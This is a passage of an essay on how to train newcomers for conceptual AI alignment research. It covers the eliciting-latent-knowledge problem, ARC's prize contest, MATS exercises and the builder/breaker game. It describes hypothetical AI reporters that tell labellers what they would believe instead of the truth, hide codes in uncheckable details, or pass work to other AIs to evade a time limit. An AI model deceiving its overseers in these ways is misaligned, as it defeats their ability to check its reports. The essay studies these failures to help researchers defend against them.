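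One commenter on the team's post doubted that people can plan important discoveries this way, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, takes a middle position. He finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight but not much help in reaching it. In one project he supervised, the researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, with no clear goal, before they found something they could test. DeepMind's team thinks exploring without a clear goal works for Lindsey's group because the group has excellent taste and early access to new models. Trainees usually have neither, so DeepMind's team recommends that they start with a tentative task, which they can change after a few days.

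That seems like sensible advice for a first project on a real model. A trainee could also write down at the start which result would make her stop, and one way she could succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal. Both take a few minutes and give her some practice at doubting a score that keeps going up.

Proxy tasks help least with problems for which nobody can think of a good one. For some problems, the team usually advises waiting until more capable models make better tasks possible. A researcher studying whether corrigibility is a coherent idea may not want to wait, and she has no score to improve in the meantime.

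## Preparing people for conceptual alignment problems

Like corrigibility, eliciting latent knowledge is an alignment problem without a score. It means getting an AI to report what it knows when its trainers can't check the answer. Alice and Carol, the newcomers in Wentworth's story, both struggle with it. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, described the problem in enough detail for outsiders to attempt it, then offered them money to try. The results show what happens when people skip the practice projects and start on a hard problem.

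### A diamond that looks safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that the owner can't operate herself. She trains a network, the *predictor*, to predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. The AI then searches for actions that lead to a video she would like.

A video can still show a diamond after the real one is gone, because some actions might replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. In the second case, a predictor that correctly predicts the camera will keep showing a diamond must in some sense represent that the picture is there, and the owner would like to get that information from it.

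She could train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Can the owner label it for training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
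|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture in front of the camera | No, because she would be fooled | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Suppose she has 10,000 labelled examples of the first two kinds. Both reporters get them all right, so she can't choose between them by their scores. If she had been fooled when labelling 100 of them, the direct translator would match 99% of her labels and the human simulator 100%, so training would favour the wrong one.

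A researcher could test a reporter by hiding the truth from the people who label the examples, as in a planted-answer task. A failure would be very informative, but a success wouldn't show that the reporter would still be honest about a theft that relied on physics no human understands, because nobody could set up or grade that test.

The problem also lacks a clear definition of success. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, it might have nothing that corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault", but translation is still fairly easy because a program can check each point for the diamond. If the predictor describes the world in a stranger way, nobody can yet say in general what would make a translation correct.

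*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. An AI that simulates its evaluators can do just as well in training as an honest one, so feedback on behaviour can't distinguish them. The title is stronger than the result, because such a method might still produce an honest AI, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internals. No series of experiments could have established the theorem, because it applies to every method of this kind, including ones nobody has tried.

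Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, counts this problem as conceptual. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates empirical from conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skills it takes to produce. Research is conceptual if people have to judge it mainly by thinking and arguing at the time they need a verdict. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A conceptual question can become empirical later, when better models make it testable.

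This distinction is useful for training because it concerns feedback. A trainee might need imagination and careful reasoning for both kinds of research, but only one kind has experiments that will show her when she has reasoned badly.

### Proposing and breaking

Christiano and colleagues substitute a game for that feedback. A *builder* proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which that method would fail. The builder must then either argue that this world makes no sense or propose something new.

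In one round, the builder suggests having a trusted person secretly tamper with the vault and label the results, which would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. The breaker replies that the reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would pass the test but still miss tricks that no human could think of. The builder then suggests having AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker answers that this might take far more computing power than training the predictor did, so developers would be tempted to skip it.

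They look for the worst case because they fear a method that works on today's AI could fail soon after AI overtakes people, leaving no time to find another. Looking for the worst case also makes the game fast, because a player can discover within an hour that an idea fails instead of waiting months for an experiment. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* recommends the game for this reason and describes it as the only method its author knows for training judgement about which broad approaches are promising.

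The feedback is only as good as the breaker, though. If both players share a mistaken assumption, neither will notice it. And if breakers can always invent another disaster, builders may consider only strange designs that survive all of them and pass over simpler ones that would have worked.

People also have to learn how to use the method. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu admits that the published accounts of it, including the one he co-wrote, say little about what to do beyond proposing solutions and finding counterexamples. He tries to fill the gap by describing different modes of research and the questions people ask in each. Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words, so he would probably have expected written advice to leave some of the gap unfilled.

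### 197 answers to an open problem

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample so far, and up to $50,000 for one that was new and promising enough or that took a new idea to refute. Entrants didn't have to solve the problem. The organisers mainly wanted to help people understand it well enough to start contributing. They encouraged "dumb" questions and offered to comment on rough outlines.

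People sent in 197 proposals by the middle of February. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and another 24 received $1,000 each as honourable mentions. The total came to $274,000, so the average full prize was about $7,800:

(274,000 − 24 × 1,000) / 32 ≈ 7,800

About one proposal in six forced the organisers to think of a new counterexample or make a more pessimistic assumption. None won the largest prize. The number of good proposals surprised the organisers, but so did their similarity. Most explored ideas the organisers had already considered, and about 90% fell into a few families.

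| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that change when the facts change but the video doesn't | The human simulator gives the same answer both times | The reporter can vary its answers at random |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | The truth should be more useful than a person's mistaken belief | The reporter can hide a code in details that people can't check |
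| Penalise very different answers about nearly identical situations | As a thief gets faster at covering the camera, the human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "there" | The predictor may store facts so that a tiny internal change, like adding "not", means a big change in the world |
| Let the reporter read only a little of the predictor | It would need the predicted video to simulate a viewer, but only the underlying facts to be honest | It sometimes takes less information to work out what a person would believe than what is true |
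| Start with a simple predictor, then adjust an honest reporter as the predictor grows | Small honest adjustments may be easier than switching to simulation | The predictor may develop a completely new way of representing the world |

Some entrants proposed adding more sensors, and many proposed having AI assistants help the labellers. The original report had already discussed both ideas. Still, these entrants took only a few weeks to reach ideas that specialists had also found worth considering, so they were presumably reasoning quite well, and their effort wasn't necessarily wasted.

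The organisers didn't publish anything systematic about the participants' backgrounds, but they weren't all newcomers. Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, whom the results credit with ideas in the prize-winning families, had already commented on the original report. Karnofsky was ineligible for a prize because he sat on the organisation's board. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round. The largest award in that round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who appears to be the same Marks who three years later led the exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective.

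So people can make a small contribution to a conceptual problem without having worked on it for years, at least if someone has stated it clearly and will answer their attempts with counterexamples. The contest doesn't show that practice projects are unnecessary, because some of the winners may have done many of them. It also tested only one part of conceptual research, since the organisers had already found the problem, explained it and decided what would count as progress.

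### A dozen trainees and a critic on the shoulder

Wentworth tried to teach more of the process at MATS in the summer of 2022. He put his trainees in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist, and someone to draw out the others' ideas and write them up. He writes in *MATS Models* that they did three weeks of exercises before starting research.

In the *game tree of alignment*, about 15 people wrote one enormous nested list. Under each strategy for making AI safe, they listed ways it could fail, then repairs, then ways the repairs could fail. In an unsigned example called *Alignment Game Tree*, one proposal is to limit an AI to five minutes per task. The breaker objects that the AI could hand the work to another AI, which could hand it to another. The builder suggests making the AI care about finishing within five minutes, and the breaker answers that defining this precisely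 may be as hard as the original problem.

Wentworth wanted trainees to notice which difficulties recurred across different strategies, and to work on those. He enjoyed the chaos of the list, but many trainees complained that it was unmanageable.

Another exercise was to "train a shoulder John". Wentworth gave people intensive feedback so that they could learn to predict his objections when he wasn't there. They spent two days on him and a third day on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI risk.

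Both exercises address a pattern that Wentworth thought he had seen in newcomers and described in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that those who prefer theory tend to reinvent older proposals for having an AI learn what people want. He thought that most then take about five years to reach something plausibly useful, and that his programme had saved the typical trainee about three of those years.

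That would be an extraordinary gain from three weeks of exercises, but the estimate is very weak evidence. Wentworth calls it tentative and subjective. He made it by comparing the trainees' project ideas with those he would expect from people three years further along, so he was judging the trainees by standards he had taught them.

His list of bad ideas is also disputable. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the most common one, using AI to help with alignment, is a reasonable direction, and that its real weakness is that it is a whole research topic rather than an idea. Carlsmith now thinks that safely automating alignment research may be central to solving the problem. If he is right, trainees who learned to dismiss that idea were wrong to dismiss it.

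*Content and takeaways from SERI MATS training program*, a more detailed record by a trainee in the next cohort, describes six weeks of online workshops, about an hour a day on four days a week. The trainee enjoyed trying to define an agent's boundary mathematically and found that it quickly led to interesting ideas. The game tree was harder for someone who didn't already know many proposals and their weaknesses. In another exercise, trainees imagined a computer that could run any program instantly and tried to write a program for it that solved an alignment problem. This trainee couldn't think how to begin, so never reached the obstacles the exercise was supposed to reveal.

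Wentworth replied that one workshop, on turning an intuition into a mathematical conjecture, had gone wrong. Many participants defined a concept but never made a claim about it. He had run the workshop before with people selected differently, and they had needed quite different help. The same exercise can apparently work for one group and fail for another, which makes it hard to recommend any of these exercises to newcomers in general.

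### Learning to disagree with the teacher

Several people worried that trainees would just learn to think like Wentworth. The statistician Radford Neal imagined a newcomer who keeps proposing ideas and being told why each won't work. One of those reasons might be wrong, and the field needs someone to notice. Neal thought people would find it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in person.

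The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suspected that the field had already suffered from too many people having a crude imaginary version of Yudkowsky in their heads. Another commenter worried that if a training programme becomes the fast route into the field, the most talented people will compete to join it, leaving few of them to find the mistakes it teaches.

Wentworth answered that he gave his trainees very little feedback on their ideas outside those few days, because he didn't want them to defer to him. He called the exercise building a "John model" so that they would keep his views separate from their own. He thought this had worked, since trainees sometimes disagreed with him and then said their imaginary John had predicted his answer.

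This is a fair reply to Neal, but it doesn't fully answer Kulveit. It shows that trainees could disagree with Wentworth's conclusions, but they might still have adopted his way of dividing up the subject, which would affect which ideas occurred to them. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the ideas they didn't have.

A programme could at least check for the more obvious kind of copying by having trainees rate a set of proposals before the training and a similar set afterwards. If their agreement with the mentor rose from 55% to 75%, but their agreement with good researchers who had never worked with him stayed at 55%, they would probably have learned little beyond his taste. If both figures rose, they might have learned something more general. For this check to work, the outside researchers would need to agree with each other, and Baig and colleagues' ten researchers hardly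 did.

### What students learn from a pendulum

Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific training helps to explain why this is so difficult. He observed that physics students often feel they have understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end. They know the law, force = mass × acceleration, but they need to apply it in forms that look quite different:

falling object: *mg* = *m* × (acceleration of the object)

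pendulum: *mg* sin θ = −*mL* × (acceleration of the angle θ)

Here *m* is the mass, *g* the strength of gravity and *L* the length of the string. There is no general rule for choosing the form a new situation needs. According to Kuhn, students learn to choose by working through problems that scientists have already solved, until they can see that a new problem resembles an old one. He called these problems *exemplars*, and borrowed Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to describe what students gain from them.

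Kuhn thought scientists make discoveries in the same way. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then worked out how a solid object swings by treating it as many small pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli later used a similar approach for water flowing out of a tank.

This account of analogy is more optimistic than the experiments with the radiation problem suggest, since most people in them missed the resemblance without a hint. But physics students get hundreds of examples, and generations of teachers have checked that they resemble each other in useful ways. In a field without agreed exemplars, nobody can be sure which resemblances are useful. Kuhn described such fields as collections of competing schools, each starting again from its own foundations.

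Conceptual alignment research seems to fit that description well. The diamond in the vault is an exemplar for people who work like Christiano, and someone who practises on it will learn to ask how a model could satisfy its trainers without doing what they wanted. That question is valuable but may not help much in deciding whether corrigibility is a coherent idea. In Kuhn's account, students normally learn by copying a teacher's way of seeing, but this is more worrying in alignment because nobody has shown that the teacher's examples are the right ones.

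Kuhn warned that a scientific education is narrow and prepares people poorly for finding a fresh approach. He thought the people who transform a field are usually young or new to it. Alignment could use such people, but historical accounts mostly leave out the newcomers who were confused, which can make newcomers seem more likely to succeed than they are.

### Physicists, minds, algorithms and experiments

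Two years after the summer programme, Wentworth had become less hopeful about training. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he said he had tried to teach people to see a way into the hard problems, but now thought nothing could replace years of technical study. He recommended recruiting people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, though not necessarily the degree, which he doesn't have himself. He thought physicists tend to see where to start on problems when others can't, and that most other technical doctorates, including those in machine learning, don't give people comparable general skills.

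His main example was the kind of researcher who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. These researchers had already chosen the subject and probably believed they could make progress on it. The example therefore doesn't show how well a typical physicist would do, or whether studying physics makes people good at this sort of thinking or merely attracts people who already are.

Wentworth's own history suggests that long preparation can take more time than it saves. In 2022 he wrote that he had spent about five years on problems close to alignment before starting on alignment itself, and that this had saved him three or four years. That is a net loss of one or two years, though he gained other things from the work. He had also noticed that philosophers made unusually fast progress, which doesn't fit easily with a preference for physicists.

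In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on these problems, recommends thinking about minds directly. He advises trainees to question basic ideas, such as what a value or a concept is, and not to expect to find the right questions in other people's writing. He thinks people who stick to neat empirical or mathematical questions will miss what matters. A researcher who realises a chess program is too simple to teach her much about minds should consider whether the same is true of everything that isn't much like a mind. If he is right, a month with a toy model is poor preparation for conceptual work.

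Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, gives almost the opposite advice to people doing machine learning research. He tells them to test their ideas against reality as soon as possible. Their ideas can be tested, so the two pieces of advice may conflict less than they seem to.

| Adviser | How to prepare | What corrects mistakes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Years of physics, mathematics or similar study | Technical problems, first solved ones and then very hard ones | The skill may not carry over, and the years are gone |
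| Benson-Tilsen | Question basic ideas about minds | Sustained doubt about one's own ideas | Nothing outside the argument may show that it is wrong |
| Christiano and Xu | Propose algorithms and try to break them | Counterexamples | Players may imagine the wrong ones |
| Chan | Run a quick experiment early | Results | The experiment may answer an easier question |

The advice overlaps more than the table shows. Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen both recommend Christiano's game, and Benson-Tilsen tells people to play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He wants beginners to attack complete plans for safe AI, because someone who works on one component can easily push the difficulty into another without noticing. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* argues that the game also suits people who want to clarify concepts before designing anything, since plans and objections can start out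 vague and become precise during play.

People who differ about so much else agree about the game, which is a reason to take it seriously, though a limited one. They have read each other's work, and none of them has compared people who played the game with people who didn't. But the game is easy to try, and it lets a trainee start on the kind of problem she hopes to work on, so she doesn't have to rely on far transfer.

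### Does machine learning help, or get in the way?

All the evidence on this question is testimony from people who have done the research or mentored others. Benson-Tilsen says that he gives his advice without evidence and doesn't know how well his mentoring worked. People may also overrate their own route into the field. Christiano, for example, trained in theoretical computer science, where researchers routinely propose an algorithm and look for an input that defeats it.

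Some knowledge of machine learning clearly helps with eliciting latent knowledge. The contest organisers suspected that better training data wouldn't be enough, and were most interested in methods that took account of the model's internal structure. An entrant who didn't know what activations are, or how training adjusts a network, would have found it very hard to propose such a method. They would also struggle to see that training does not select between two reporters with the same score.

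It is less clear how much practice she needs. The trainee who kept a record of the workshops got stuck during the week of experiments, while analysing a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and concluded that such skills might be worth improving. They also decided that they preferred theory and writing. A few weeks of building and testing small models might have removed the obstacle, but the account gives no reason to think that a year of it would have improved their theoretical work.

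Wentworth suspects that too much practice does harm. He guesses that people improve more slowly when they concentrate on the technical details of one approach and rarely argue with anyone who thinks it is the wrong one. This is plausible, and Bilalić's experiments with chess players show that a familiar solution can narrow people's search without their noticing. But Wentworth attributes the harm to the lack of argument at least as much as to the technical work, and someone could train networks while regularly defending the project to a sceptic.

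Carlsmith's view of the field gives another reason to learn empirical work. He thinks a large amount of ordinary experimental research may be enough to build AI that can do alignment research as well as the best people, and that this AI could then help with the conceptual problems. He is only cautiously optimistic about this, and people would still have to judge conceptual work they can't test. Benson-Tilsen considers ordinary science too slow to solve alignment. They therefore disagree about how many people should prepare for conceptual work and how to prepare them.

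Someone who has already chosen to work on eliciting latent knowledge could sensibly start by training a small reporter on easy questions and seeing what it does when the labels are wrong. She would learn the methods by using them on the problem itself. She wouldn't learn from the experiment how to recognise an honest answer about something no human understands, so she would also need to start proposing solutions and asking other people to find cases where they fail.
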